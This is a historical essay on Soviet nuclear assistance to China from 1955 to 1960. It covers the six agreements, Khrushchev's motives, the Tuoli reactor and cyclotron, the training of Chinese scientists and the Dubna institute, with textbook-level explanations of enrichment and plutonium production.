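# Soviet nuclear assistance to China in the 1950s and its withdrawal

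## Why Moscow agreed to help and what a bomb programme needed

Between 1955 and 1960 the Soviet Union helped the People's Republic of China start a nuclear industry. It supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles for physics experiments), helped look for uranium, trained Chinese scientists, delivered most of a plant for making bomb-grade uranium, and sent weapon designers to lecture on how an atomic bomb works. In October 1957 it also promised a sample bomb, but in June 1959 it told China that it was suspending delivery, and it never sent the bomb. The last Soviet nuclear specialists had left China by late August 1960. On 16 October 1964 China exploded its own atomic bomb at Lop Nor, in the far western region of Xinjiang.

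The Soviet and Chinese governments gave opposite accounts of how China was able to build a bomb. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who had both granted the aid and ended it, told a visiting Japanese politician shortly before the test that the Chinese could explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had given them the equipment and taught them how. The official Chinese history of the nuclear industry calls the Soviet help inadequate and credits China's own scientists. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa, 2019) aims to revise that history using Soviet records. Neither government's account fits the dates well. If China could not do without the aid, the programme ought to have stopped when the Soviet Union withdrew it in 1960, with many plants unfinished. But if the aid counted for little, China must have gone from first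 decision to working bomb in under ten years more or less alone, with hardly any nuclear physicists and under a Western trade embargo. Some parts of a bomb programme had reached China before the cutoff and others had not, so the parts need to be examined separately.

### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus into fragments that fly apart with great energy, and the split releases two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. This chain reaction has to spread through the material in about a millionth of a second, before the explosion scatters it. The few substances that can do this are called fissile materials. Bomb-makers use two of them, plutonium and uranium that consists mostly of the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are forms of one element that differ in weight). They also need a critical mass of the material in one place,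 because too many neutrons escape through the surface of a smaller lump.

A bomb programme starts with uranium ore, which geologists have to find and miners dig out. Chemical plants then purify the uranium and convert it into metal or oxide fuel for a reactor or, for enrichment, into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed.

The uranium route to a bomb is simple in principle but very difficult in practice. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two because they are the same element. Enrichment has to exploit their tiny difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, the method used at the plant that China built at Lanzhou with Soviet equipment, pumps push uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. A molecule containing uranium-235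 weighs 349 units, against 352 for one containing uranium-238, so on average it moves faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043, and passes through the pores more often by the same factor. Each barrier therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a per cent. Reaching the roughly 90 per cent uranium-235 that bomb designers want means multiplying that ratio about 1,200-fold, which would take some 1,700 perfect barriers in series. Real barriers are much less efficient, so real plants use several thousand.

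The plutonium route avoids the isotope problem by making a different element. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, over a few days, into plutonium-239. Chemists can then separate the plutonium from the uranium, because the two behave differently in solution. This step, called reprocessing, is hard mainly because the fuel comes out of the reactor so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely, behind thick shielding. Making plutonium in quantity also takes a large reactor. In April 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and Vyacheslav Malyshev, who ran the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building (the Soviet nuclear ministry), proposed giving China a reactor of up to five megawatts. In their letter, which Ichikawa translates in part, they estimated that it would yield no more than five grams of plutonium a day. The first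 plutonium bombs held about six kilograms, so the reactor would have had to run without a break for more than three years to make enough for one bomb. China would still have needed a reprocessing plant to get the plutonium out.

Producing fissile material is the slow and expensive part of a bomb programme, but designers must then turn it into a weapon. They have to assemble a critical mass faster than the chain reaction can blow it apart. They can fire one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel, or squeeze a ball of uranium or plutonium with a surrounding shell of ordinary explosive. Only this second method, implosion, is practical for plutonium. The programme also needs a test site, instruments to measure the explosion, and a missile or aircraft to carry the bomb.

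Much of this chain is useful for both electricity and weapons, including mines, purification plants, a research reactor and physicists who know how neutrons behave. Shen and Xia place the divide between civilian and military work at isotope separation, reprocessing and the detonation itself, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union each took five to seven years to cross it. Until October 1957, Soviet help to China was limited to the shared part of the chain.

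### Mao's decision and the state of Chinese physics

Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in August 1946, partly to reassure his own side. But afterwards, according to Shen and Xia, the party's secret service began recruiting Chinese scientists overseas, especially specialists in rockets and nuclear energy. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet test, and Mao came home from Moscow more determined that China should have its own weapons instead of relying on a Soviet guarantee. American atomic threats in the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954-55 gave him a practical reason to want them. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* adds status as a motive. Western governments refused to accept the People's Republic as China's representative at the United Nations, and in the scholar Nicola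 Horsburgh Leveringhaus's interpretation, Mao assumed that nuclear weapons would raise its rank.

Progress in prospecting for uranium ore in Liaoning, in the north-east, and Guangxi, in the south, prompted the leadership to make a decision. On 15 January 1955 the party's Secretariat met, with other leaders present, to hear reports from Li Siguang, the geology minister, his deputy Liu Jie, and Qian Sanqiang, the head of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. Mao then said that other business had kept the leadership from the matter and that it was time to put it on the agenda. He told them that with Soviet help China must succeed, and that it could also succeed by itself: "As long as we have people and resources, we can create miracles!" The meeting approved a weapons programme under the code name 02. On 18 February the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a formal plan for it.

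China lacked trained people. On 31 January Premier Zhou Enlai addressed the State Council, the government's cabinet, in a speech that Shen and Xia print in translation. Its formal subject was the peaceful use of atomic energy. Zhou said that China needed at least 300 to 500 specialists, did not have them, and would have to wait four or five years for students who began now. Universities had in the past put weak students into physics, and good physicists were in administrative posts. Qian Sanqiang ran his institute but was also secretary general of the Academy and vice-chairman of the Youth Federation, and Qian Weichang and Zhou Peiyuan were deans of studies at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Zhou Enlai wanted them all back in research, and said a university left without a dean could appoint an honorary one. He asked Yang Xiufeng, the minister of higher education, whether he understood atomic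 energy. Yang said that he did not, and Zhou told him to sit in on some courses. Three ministries had about 80,000 people in drilling and similar work, and Zhou wanted all of them to be able to recognise uranium-bearing rock. Despite these shortages, he told the cabinet that atomic weapons were not very hard to master, given Soviet help and serious work.

Soviet physicists had come to a similar view of China's strength in the field. In April 1954 Malyshev and Kurchatov wrote that Chinese nuclear physics stood at a low level but that the country had several very good physicists. They listed a student of Max Born and a student of Wolfgang Pauli, two of the founders of quantum theory, and a man whom they credited with discovering that uranium can split into three parts instead of two. China therefore had a few excellent physicists, some of them recently returned from Western laboratories, but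 very few trained people to work under them. To fill the gap, the Chinese party's Central Committee issued a circular in April 1956 calling for 2,462 university graduates and 760 technical school graduates to go into atomic work that year, and for other departments to give up experienced staff.

### Khrushchev's two offers

Mao had already asked Khrushchev for help before the January meeting. In October 1954 Khrushchev, then first secretary of the Soviet party and still competing to succeed Stalin, visited China. Mao told him that he was interested in atomic energy and nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. According to the recollections that Shen and Xia use, the request surprised Khrushchev, who paused and then advised against it. He argued that Soviet weapons already protected China and that a nuclear programme would use capital the economy badly needed. Instead he offered a very small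 research reactor on which Chinese technicians could train and physicists could do experiments. The historian Victor Gobarev treats the meeting as a refusal, while Shen and Xia insist that it was a compromise. Both descriptions seem fair, since Khrushchev offered help with training and research but none with weapons.

For nearly three years Moscow held to that position, enlarging civilian aid and stalling on the rest. Ivan Arkhipov, who headed the Soviet specialists in China, recalled that Chinese officials repeatedly said they wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb, and that the Soviet side declined to respond. When China asked for comprehensive help with missiles in August 1956, Moscow offered teaching materials, some lecturers and places for fifty students the following month. Shen and Xia trace this reluctance to disarmament diplomacy. The Soviet Union was proposing a ban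 on nuclear tests to the United States and Britain and wanted China's backing, which gave Beijing leverage. But a Chinese weapons programme would have undercut the Soviet proposals.

In 1957 Moscow changed its position. In June, after a struggle that nearly cost Khrushchev his post, the Soviet Central Committee expelled his rivals Georgy Malenkov, Lazar Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov as an "anti-party group". On 5 July Khrushchev sent Anastas Mikoyan, a senior colleague, to China to find out what Mao thought, and Mao declared his support. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw China's advanced weapons, had asked Arkhipov in June for help with atomic bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov had said that he must wait for instructions. On 22 July Arkhipov told Nie that Moscow was willing. Nie then led a delegation of more than forty people to Moscow, and on 15 October the two sides signed the 1957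 agreement, in which the Soviet Union undertook to help China research and produce atomic bombs. China continued its diplomatic support. That December, according to the Wilson Center's account, Beijing publicly endorsed a Soviet proposal to halt nuclear tests for two to three years, while building a programme that would lead to a Chinese test.

### The six agreements

Shen and Xia count six Sino-Soviet agreements on nuclear science and industry. Citing a former official of the Second Ministry, which ran China's nuclear industry, they add that the agreements together covered nearly every stage, from prospecting to the test explosion.

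| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 20 January 1955 | Prospecting for uranium in China |
| 27 April 1955 | Nuclear physics: research reactor, cyclotron and training |
| July-August 1956 | Uranium prospecting and mining, on revised terms |
| 17 August 1956 | Construction of nuclear plants and laboratories |
| 15 October 1957 | Research and production of nuclear weapons, and missiles |
| 29 September 1958 | Details and completion dates for the industrial projects |

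The count leaves out two related agreements, one from March 1956 that founded a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and one from March 1957 on teaching rocketry.

The Soviet and Chinese governments signed their earliest uranium accord on 20 January 1955, three days after Moscow announced its atomic aid. Shen and Xia give this date in their narrative, but their summary list puts the accord in 1954. The historian Austin Jersild, in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry paper of August 1956 that refers to "the 20 January 1955 agreement", and he dates the six accords he counts to between 1955 and 1958.

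### Debt, conviction or competition

Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev gave China nuclear help to win and then reward Mao's political support. In 1954 he wanted that support against his rivals and gave a reactor to get it. In 1957 he gave weapons technology in return for support he had already received at a dangerous moment. They base this on timing. Seventeen days after Khrushchev sent Mikoyan to China, Moscow suddenly granted a request it had long put off. They write that they "strongly believe" Khrushchev personally made the decision to reward Mao, and the wording is fair because they cite no Soviet document in which he gives that reason. Roderick MacFarquhar, a historian of Mao's China, had reached the same conclusion in the early 1980s, before the archives opened.

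One objection to this explanation is about timing. Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024), in *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, hold that Khrushchev decided to help with weapons in the spring of 1957. That would be before he had beaten his rivals and before Mao had done anything to earn a reward. They rely on an article by Evgeny Negin, a Soviet bomb designer who lectured in China, and Yuri Smirnov. According to Ichikawa, Negin and Smirnov based this part of their account on conversations with Evgeny Vorobyev, the physicist who led a Soviet team to Beijing in May 1957, because Vorobyev left no record of his own. Recollections from so long afterwards can easily confuse spring with summer. Vorobyev's team did arrive in May, but it went to a research institute to train staff, which fits civilian aid just as well. Arkhipov, the senior Soviet adviser in China,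 still had no instructions on bombs in June. Ichikawa also dates the secret agreement on a model bomb to 15 May 1957, following the Russian historian B. T. Kulik. That looks like a slip for 15 October, the date that the other accounts give and the only one that fits Nie's journey.

The evidence for a spring date is therefore weak, though Soviet policy had begun to shift before June. In March 1957, after half a year of Chinese requests, Moscow agreed to provide two sample rockets and five specialists to help organise teaching on them. Shen and Xia link this to China's help in the Polish and Hungarian crises of October 1956, when Soviet control of eastern Europe had looked shaky. On that account, Moscow was also repaying a debt, but an earlier one. Most likely, Khrushchev had been growing more dependent on Mao since late 1956, and the events of June and July persuaded him to help with the bomb.

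Gobarev, whose view Shen and Xia summarise in order to dispute it, sees Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution, a man who regarded China as his country's most important ally and shared the bomb in that spirit. Khrushchev's memoirs support this up to a point. Pantsov and Pivovarov quote a passage in which he recalls that "in our common interests it was necessary to create defensive means" together with the Chinese. But he dictated the memoirs after the alliance had collapsed, when it suited him to appear generous. His conduct does not fit Gobarev's view very well either, since a leader moved mainly by solidarity would hardly have told Mao in 1954 to spend the money elsewhere, or answered a request for missiles in 1956 with fifty student places. Shen and Xia accept that China's weight in the socialist bloc was one reason for the aid but rank Khrushchev's troubles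 at home above it, so the dispute is partly about how much each reason mattered. A debt to Mao does not by itself explain why Khrushchev gave him bomb technology rather than steel mills or loans. Conviction explains that choice, because only a man who took the alliance to be permanent would have made it.

Letters from the nuclear ministry, published only in 2013, the year after Shen and Xia's paper, change the explanation most, at least for the early aid. On 29 April 1954, more than five months before Khrushchev's visit, Malyshev and Kurchatov wrote to Malenkov, who was then premier. They warned that the United States was developing nuclear research in western Europe to use the results for its own military ends, and said the Soviet Union should do the same with the scientists of its own bloc. For China they proposed a heavy-water reactor, a cyclotron and a smaller accelerator, along with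 seven tons of heavy water and three to four tons of uranium metal. The sums Ichikawa reports total 56 million roubles. They promised that with this equipment China would overtake France and rank behind only the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and Canada. On 28 December Malyshev, Kurchatov and the deputy minister Boris Vannikov wrote to the party's Central Committee. They pointed to American help for Belgium, West Germany, Switzerland, Norway, Japan and others, and asked for reactors and accelerators for Poland and Czechoslovakia as well as China.

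Three weeks later, on 17 January 1955, the Soviet government announced atomic aid for China and several east European countries. According to Shen and Xia, the announcement was apparently a result of Mao's meeting two days earlier. The December letter makes that hard to believe, and at the meeting Mao himself had described Soviet assistance as something China was already receiving. The reactor and cyclotron that China got under the April 1955 agreement were also broadly what the ministry had drafted and priced a year before. The civilian aid can therefore be explained without any special debt to Mao. There is no proof in the letters, however, that Khrushchev was acting on them in Beijing. The April letter went to his rival Malenkov, and if Mao's request really surprised Khrushchev, he may never have seen that letter.

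Ichikawa finds two further Soviet interests in the letters, scientific contact and uranium. Soviet physicists had spent the early Cold War cut off from Western colleagues, while some Chinese physicists had worked with those colleagues only a few years before. The interest in scientific contact is partly his inference, but the care with which Kurchatov and Malyshev listed names and teachers supports it. The December letter mentions the uranium deposits in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the same sentence as the reactors, and the accord of January 1955 allowed China to sell Moscow whatever ore it did not need. Ichikawa takes this to mean that the ministry wanted the ore and was also thinking of the bloc's combined strength in a nuclear war.

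Ichikawa notes that Soviet interest in Chinese ore cooled after Soviet geologists found rich deposits in Kazakhstan and elsewhere in Central Asia from 1956. Shen and Xia report that in July of that year Moscow proposed to withdraw its investment from the Chinese mines and leave China to manage them. They therefore reject the older view of John Lewis and Xue Litai that the need for Chinese ore had led Moscow to pledge full-scale help. Jersild, citing papers from the same Foreign Ministry file, describes nearly the opposite. In his account, the revision ended a rule that kept Chinese uranium at home and opened the way to exports. He places the change in January 1955, though the papers in his notes date from July and August 1956. Both accounts could be true if China took over the mines and sold more of their ore. Even on Jersild's reading, though, ore does not explain the 1957 agreement. Czechoslovakia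 and Poland also had uranium, and Mikhail Pervukhin, who handled the negotiations on the Soviet side, told Nie that the Soviet Union had never offered such an agreement before.

The offers of 1954 and 1957 therefore seem to have had different causes. The nuclear ministry and its scientists wanted the reactor and the training programme, and Moscow gave similar help to several allies as a matter of policy. The weapons help went only to China and depended far more on Khrushchev himself and on how badly he needed Mao's support in the summer of 1957.

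## The research reactor, the cyclotron and the training of Chinese scientists

On 27 April 1955 the Soviet and Chinese governments signed the agreement that brought China its first reactor and cyclotron, with the stated purpose of serving China's national economy. According to Shen and Xia, Soviet specialists would help China design and build a heavy-water research reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts and a cyclotron of 12.5 to 25 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of particle energy). The Soviet Union would also train Chinese physicists and technicians and supply technical literature and enough nuclear fuel to keep the reactor running.

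China had no other supplier. The United States began to promote civilian nuclear cooperation after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, and thousands of scientists shared their research at conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) notes that none of them came from the People's Republic, because it did not represent China in the United Nations system.

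In October 1955 China founded a research station for the two machines at Tuoli, on the south-western outskirts of Beijing, and construction began in May 1956. N. V. Solonov and A. G. Alekseev led the Soviet team. In September 1956 the Chinese authorities merged the station with Qian Sanqiang's Institute of Physics. From the end of that year the institute reported to both the Academy of Sciences and the Second Ministry (then still called the Third), and the ministry had more say. Much of the Soviet aid, though still officially civilian, therefore went to a laboratory under the ministry that would later build the bomb.

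### What the two machines do

Malyshev and Kurchatov proposed a heavy-water reactor for China in 1954. Fission releases neutrons at nearly 20,000 kilometres a second, but uranium-235 captures slow neutrons far more readily. Designers therefore surround the uranium with a moderator, a substance whose light nuclei slow the neutrons through collisions. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs so many that natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction in it. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, absorbs very few, so a country without an enrichment plant can run a heavy-water reactor on natural uranium.

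The Tuoli reactor produced about 7 megawatts of heat, tiny for a power station but ample for research. Physicists could put samples inside it to measure how strongly materials absorb neutrons, and chemists could use it to make radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry. Its operators learned to bring a chain reaction to the critical point, where each fission causes on average one more, and to hold it there. They first reached that point on 13 June 1958.

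A cyclotron accelerates charged particles as they circle between the poles of a large electromagnet. An alternating voltage pushes them forward twice in every turn, and their orbits widen until they leave at the edge as a beam. Their final energy is E = q²B²r²/2m, where q is the particle's charge, m its mass, B the strength of the magnetic field and r the radius of the last orbit. The magnet poles at Tuoli were 1.2 metres across. If the last orbit had a radius of half a metre and the field was about 1.45 tesla, which an iron magnet can easily reach, the formula gives 12.6 MeV for deuterons (the nuclei of heavy hydrogen) and twice as much for helium nuclei, which have twice the charge and twice the mass. The agreement's range of 12.5 to 25 MeV therefore probably describes a single machine accelerating two kinds of particle.

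The cyclotron was probably more relevant to bomb design than the reactor. A bomb has no moderator, so its chain reaction runs on fast neutrons, and designers need to know how uranium and the metal around it respond to them. A cyclotron beam can knock fast neutrons out of a suitable target, whereas most of the neutrons in a heavy-water reactor are slow. Xing, Li and Liu, in the state television report *走进核工业“摇篮”* ("Into the cradle of the nuclear industry"), write that scientists gathered many of the key measurements for China's bombs and nuclear submarine at the institute. They do not separate the two machines' contributions, and a report from an official press tour is likely to favour its hosts, but their claim is consistent with the physics.

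The Soviet side handed over both machines on 27 September 1958. Shen and Xia give the year as 1957 in both their text and their timeline, but this must be a slip, because they cite the *People's Daily* of 28 September 1958 for the ceremony and say that the machines were ready in June 1958. The equipment was officially for peaceful use, but in a speech at the handover Nie Rongzhen said that it would speed up atomic science in China and added, "The imperialists can no longer monopolize atomic weapons."

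### Who designed and built them

According to the official Chinese history of the nuclear industry, in the passage Ichikawa translates, the Soviet side was responsible for the first-stage design of the reactor and the cyclotron. Chinese engineers supplied the survey data and a sketch of the site layout, helped review that design, and then drew up the construction plans. Soviet specialists also supervised construction and got the equipment running.

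A claim by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, two scholars at China's National University of Defence Technology, seems to contradict this. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports their claim that the Soviet Union promised initial designs for the reactor and the cyclotron but never provided them, although Soviet engineers supervised construction and fixed faults in the equipment. The essay uses the missing designs as its main example of why China did not depend on Soviet aid.

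The example does not support so strong a claim. The reactor was finished two years and four months after construction started, and it worked. The official history's compilers had good reason to play down the Soviet contribution, yet they credit the Soviet side with the first design, so their testimony on this point is unusually strong. Shen and Xia also quote Liu and Liu themselves listing the heavy-water reactor, unlike the gaseous diffusion plant, among the areas where the Soviet Union did transfer advanced technology. Perhaps Soviet engineers did the design work but never gave their Chinese colleagues the full set of documents. In that case China would have received a working reactor without the design calculations, and its engineers would have had to reconstruct them before they could design a bigger one.

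By the end of 1956 Yang Chengzhong, a physicist at the institute, and his colleagues had designed and built a 400,000-electronvolt accelerator without waiting for Soviet equipment. The cyclotron's deuterons had about thirty times as much energy, and Chinese industry could hardly have made that jump alone in two years. The institute later built cyclotrons of its own. *60 Years of Innovation and Development for Cyclotron at CIAE*, a survey by the institute's successor, starts with the first beam in 1958 and ends with a 100 MeV proton machine and small cyclotrons for hospitals. Most of these machines came decades later, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese engineers could do unaided in 1960.

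### Why the reactor could not supply a bomb

A reactor's plutonium output depends directly on its power. Running at one megawatt for a day releases 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules. Each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so this takes some 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions and uses up about one gram of uranium-235. One neutron from each fission has to cause the next fission, while some others escape or are absorbed by other materials. In a heavy-water reactor fuelled with natural uranium, uranium-238 captures on average somewhat fewer than one neutron per fission and turns into plutonium. Such a reactor therefore makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day. This agrees with the April 1954 letter in which Malyshev and Kurchatov put the ceiling for a 5-megawatt reactor at 5 grams a day.

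The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its "significant quantity", the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The first plutonium bombs contained about 6 kilograms, but the agency's figure allows for losses in manufacture. At 5 grams a day, the reactor would have to run at full power without a stop for 1,600 days, or almost four and a half years, to produce 8 kilograms.

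The reactor at Tuoli was somewhat larger than the one in the letter. At 7 megawatts it could make at most about 7 grams of plutonium a day, so it would need some 1,140 days of continuous running to make enough for one bomb. Even at the 10 megawatts that the agreement allowed, it would need 800 days. But operators shut a research reactor down to change samples and fuel, and if the Tuoli reactor ran half the time at 7 megawatts, it would need more than six years. China also had no industrial plant for reprocessing the fuel. By contrast, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied.

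Tuoli could give Chinese scientists practical experience. With Soviet help, the institute's chemists extracted a small quantity of plutonium from a heavy-water reactor, according to Shen and Xia. Chemists could use a few grams to learn how plutonium behaves in solution and how to handle it safely, though that amount would not have brought China measurably closer to a bomb.

Malyshev and Kurchatov called the programme "only the first step" and then gave the 5-gram ceiling on plutonium. This reads more like an apology for a small beginning than a reassurance to Malenkov, the premier, that the reactor was harmless, since they offered the low output as evidence of how far China still had to go. The leadership above them was more cautious. Cui and Wang (2025), in *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs*, describe how Moscow had turned down Chinese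 requests for help with a bomb on the grounds that China lacked the economy and the science for one. In their view, that assessment did not change when civilian aid began, or even when the aid expanded to weapons in 1957. If they are right, Soviet leaders could supply a small reactor without much worry because they did not expect China to be able to build a bomb for a long time.

### The order of April 1956

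The two machines needed several thousand people to run them, supply them and use their results. In the *Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Circular concerning the Transfer of Cadres* (1956, Wilson Center Digital Archive), the Central Committee demanded 1,895 cadres (salaried officials and specialists), of whom 819 were technical staff, and 5,055 workers, besides the 2,462 university graduates and 760 technical school graduates. The order went out only on 23 April, but all the transferred staff had to be in place in two batches, by May and July. They were to start studying and working under Soviet experts at once.

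The four groups add up to 10,172 people, almost exactly half of them workers. Only 4,041 had technical training, counting every graduate along with the technical cadres. The order covered uranium prospecting, mining and smelting, the production of chemicals and special instruments, reactors, accelerators and research, so not all of these people went to Tuoli. The Central Committee admitted that every department was already short of staff and told the provinces and ministries to manage anyway. It also increased funding. According to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, the state's science and technology budget grew more than sixfold in a single year, to almost $100 million in 1956.

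In December 1955 a Soviet delegation under the physicist I. I. Novikov brought films and books on nuclear science to China. Its seven scientists lectured on the peaceful uses of atomic energy to 1,400 senior officials, including Zhou Enlai. On 26 December Zhou went through a draft of China's nuclear programme for 1956 to 1967 with Novikov, the Soviet ambassador Pavel Yudin, and Arkhipov.

In the summer of 1957 Mao launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign against critics of the party, and it fell hardest on experts and scientists. According to the same essay, 30 per cent of Peking University's physics graduates were labelled rightists and sent into rural exile, though it does not make clear which graduating years the figure covers. Even a fraction of that loss would have hurt a programme that had so few physicists in 1955.

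### Vorobyev in Beijing

Evgeny Vorobyev, who arrived in Beijing in May 1957 with about a dozen specialists, had worked on the Soviet bomb project since he was a student. In 1952, on Kurchatov's recommendation, he became scientific head of a plant at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed plutonium production site in the Urals. Ichikawa, who gives these details, adds that the order to go to China came from Ivan Serbin, head of the defence section of the Soviet party's Central Committee. Moscow had thus chosen someone from its weapons programme for a teaching mission, months before it agreed to help China with weapons.

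Vorobyev stayed as the institute's scientific adviser until November 1959 and got on well with Qian Sanqiang. His team trained Chinese specialists to work with enriched uranium and plutonium, wrote course plans and teaching materials, and supervised experiments on the reactor. S. A. Zakolupin took charge of chemistry and radiation chemistry, and A. A. Zadikyan of industrial applications. In the summer of 1958, at Kurchatov's direction, Vorobyev also lectured at the Academy of Sciences on thermonuclear fusion, the reaction that powers a hydrogen bomb. Meng Gefei, then one of the institute's leaders, later credited him with teaching the Chinese staff how to build reactors, organise a research programme and overcome technical problems.

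Much of what the team passed on was tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by working beside experts and cannot fully write down. A manual can describe how to bring a reactor to the critical point, but a new operator also has to learn what normal instrument readings look like and when a small drift matters. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who studies nuclear assistance, counts access to such knowledge among the main benefits of foreign help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes him but argues that in China's case the help became a hindrance in the longer run. Its evidence concerns vague or undelivered documents, though, and has little bearing on what the Chinese staff learned from several years of daily work with Vorobyev's team.

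Shen and Xia write that the institute had only about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left two and a half years later. The second number cannot be a count of physicists. Zhou Enlai had said in 1955 that a student needed four or five years to become a specialist, and only 2,462 new university graduates were found for the entire nuclear programme under the order of April 1956. The figure of 6,000 almost certainly covers everyone who worked at the institute, including technicians and workers. The figure of 60 seems too narrow. In the spring of 1957 the institute sent 36 scientific and technical staff under Yang Chengzhong to found a branch in Lanzhou, which would have been more than half of such staff if it had employed only 60. The institute certainly grew very fast, but the hundredfold increase comes from comparing a small core of physicists with a whole workforce.

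Counts of the Soviet specialists also vary. Shen and Xia report that 233 came between July 1955 and the end of 1959 to help design and build nuclear plants. Yuan Chenglong, a former vice-minister of the Second Ministry, remembered more than 1,000 in the ministry, and a Russian account gives 640 for the whole nuclear programme. These totals may not conflict, since the lowest seems to cover only design and construction. Over the same period, about 260 Chinese received training and experience in nuclear engineering and design, some in China and some in the Soviet Union. This was slightly fewer than the 300 to 500 specialists Zhou had asked for, although he was probably thinking mainly of scientists.

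Other Chinese studied abroad. According to the Wilson Center, the six agreements covered, among other things, the education of Chinese nuclear physics students in the Soviet Union. An encyclopedia entry, *China and weapons of mass destruction*, states that Qian Sanqiang and two colleagues chose 350 students to study in the Soviet Union and other Warsaw Pact countries. That number is plausible but rests on weaker evidence than the others.

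Secrecy limited what the teachers could teach. Meng remembered that Vorobyev wanted to answer Chinese questions about nuclear submarines but had to protect Soviet secrets, and the conflict wore him down. According to a report that reached the Soviet Central Committee in 1957, several advisers who went to China as teachers had received no briefing on what they could disclose. Afraid of punishment, they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in the newspapers. Meng also said that before the 1957 agreement none of the Soviet papers that China received discussed nuclear weapons. Vorobyev's lessons on plutonium and enriched uranium were still useful to a weapons programme, because the chemistry of plutonium is the same whatever its use.

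China still relied on the Soviet Union for the reactor's fuel. This gave Moscow only weak control over the reactor after the handover, because a research reactor uses little fuel and China was already developing its own mines.

### Dubna

China also gained a share in a laboratory in the Soviet Union. In March 1956 the Soviet Union invited every socialist country except North Vietnam to discuss a common nuclear institute, and Liu Jie and Qian Sanqiang represented China. On 26 March eleven countries signed the founding resolution for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna. The Soviet Union agreed to pay half the costs and China a fifth, more than any other member except the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia put Soviet spending on equipment and buildings at 520 million roubles in the first six months, more than nine times the 56 million that the nuclear ministry had budgeted in 1954 for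 all its proposed equipment for China. China got the use of machines it could not have afforded, and under the institute's rules all members received the scientific results.

The best-known of those machines was a 680 MeV synchrocyclotron, a cyclotron that adjusts the timing of its voltage to keep in step with very fast particles. Shen and Xia call it the largest in the world at the time. They also write that Dubna laid, "to a large extent", the theoretical and personnel foundation of the Chinese weapons programme. The claim about personnel is convincing, since several leading physicists worked there, but the claim about theory is harder to accept. Neutrons from fission carry about 2 MeV on average, so experiments at hundreds of MeV belong to another branch of physics, the study of short-lived particles that play no part in a chain reaction. Wang Ganchang, the most senior Chinese physicist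 at Dubna, led a group there that discovered one of these particles, the anti-sigma-minus hyperon, which was a notable result but of no use in designing a bomb.

At Dubna, Chinese physicists worked at the forefront of their field, with good equipment and colleagues who argued with them. Wang said of his Soviet hosts, "Whatever we didn't know, they would tell us." Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist who, like Wang, later worked on the bomb, praised the laboratory's open debates and how quickly it absorbed results from abroad. Shen and Xia take Zhou's words from the *People's Daily* of 18 April 1957, when a Chinese scientist could hardly have complained about the Soviet Union in print. But scientists shut out of the Geneva conference would have had good reason to value such contact. Soviet visitors to China valued it too. Ichikawa found that the biophysicist Gleb Frank was impressed by the radiation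 research he saw in Beijing.

Wang worked at the institute at Dubna, near Moscow, from September 1956 to February 1960 and was its vice-director from January 1959. He kept that post for eight months after the Soviet Union told his government, in the 1959 letter, that it would not supply the prototype bomb.

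## The 1957 agreement and the plants for making bomb fuel

The laboratory at Tuoli gave China trained people and a few grams of plutonium. Making enough fuel for a bomb required mines, mills and either an enrichment plant or a large reactor, and the Chinese government began arranging for these before Moscow agreed to help with weapons. On 17 August 1956 Li Fuchun, chairman of the State Planning Commission, signed an agreement in Moscow under which the Soviet Union would help China set up an atomic energy industry.

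Shen and Xia write that Soviet aid carefully avoided military applications until October 1957. Two letters they print in translation suggest that the 1956 agreement was less harmless. On 11 July 1957 Nie Rongzhen told Zhou Enlai that the plan for the nuclear industry was still undecided and that it was especially unclear what to do once China had made enriched uranium. On 12 August Zhang Wentian, the first vice-minister of foreign affairs, wrote to the Soviet chargé d'affaires about what should follow the production of enriched uranium and plutonium. Both men evidently took it as settled that China would produce these materials with Soviet help. Soviet officials could still call the plants civilian, since many power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium, but the same kind of plant can also enrich uranium to bomb grade. It seems that Moscow agreed to help with the slowest and most expensive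 part of making a bomb more than a year before it agreed to help with the bomb itself. None of these plants was working by October 1957, so the help that had reached China was still of a kind common to civilian and weapons programmes.

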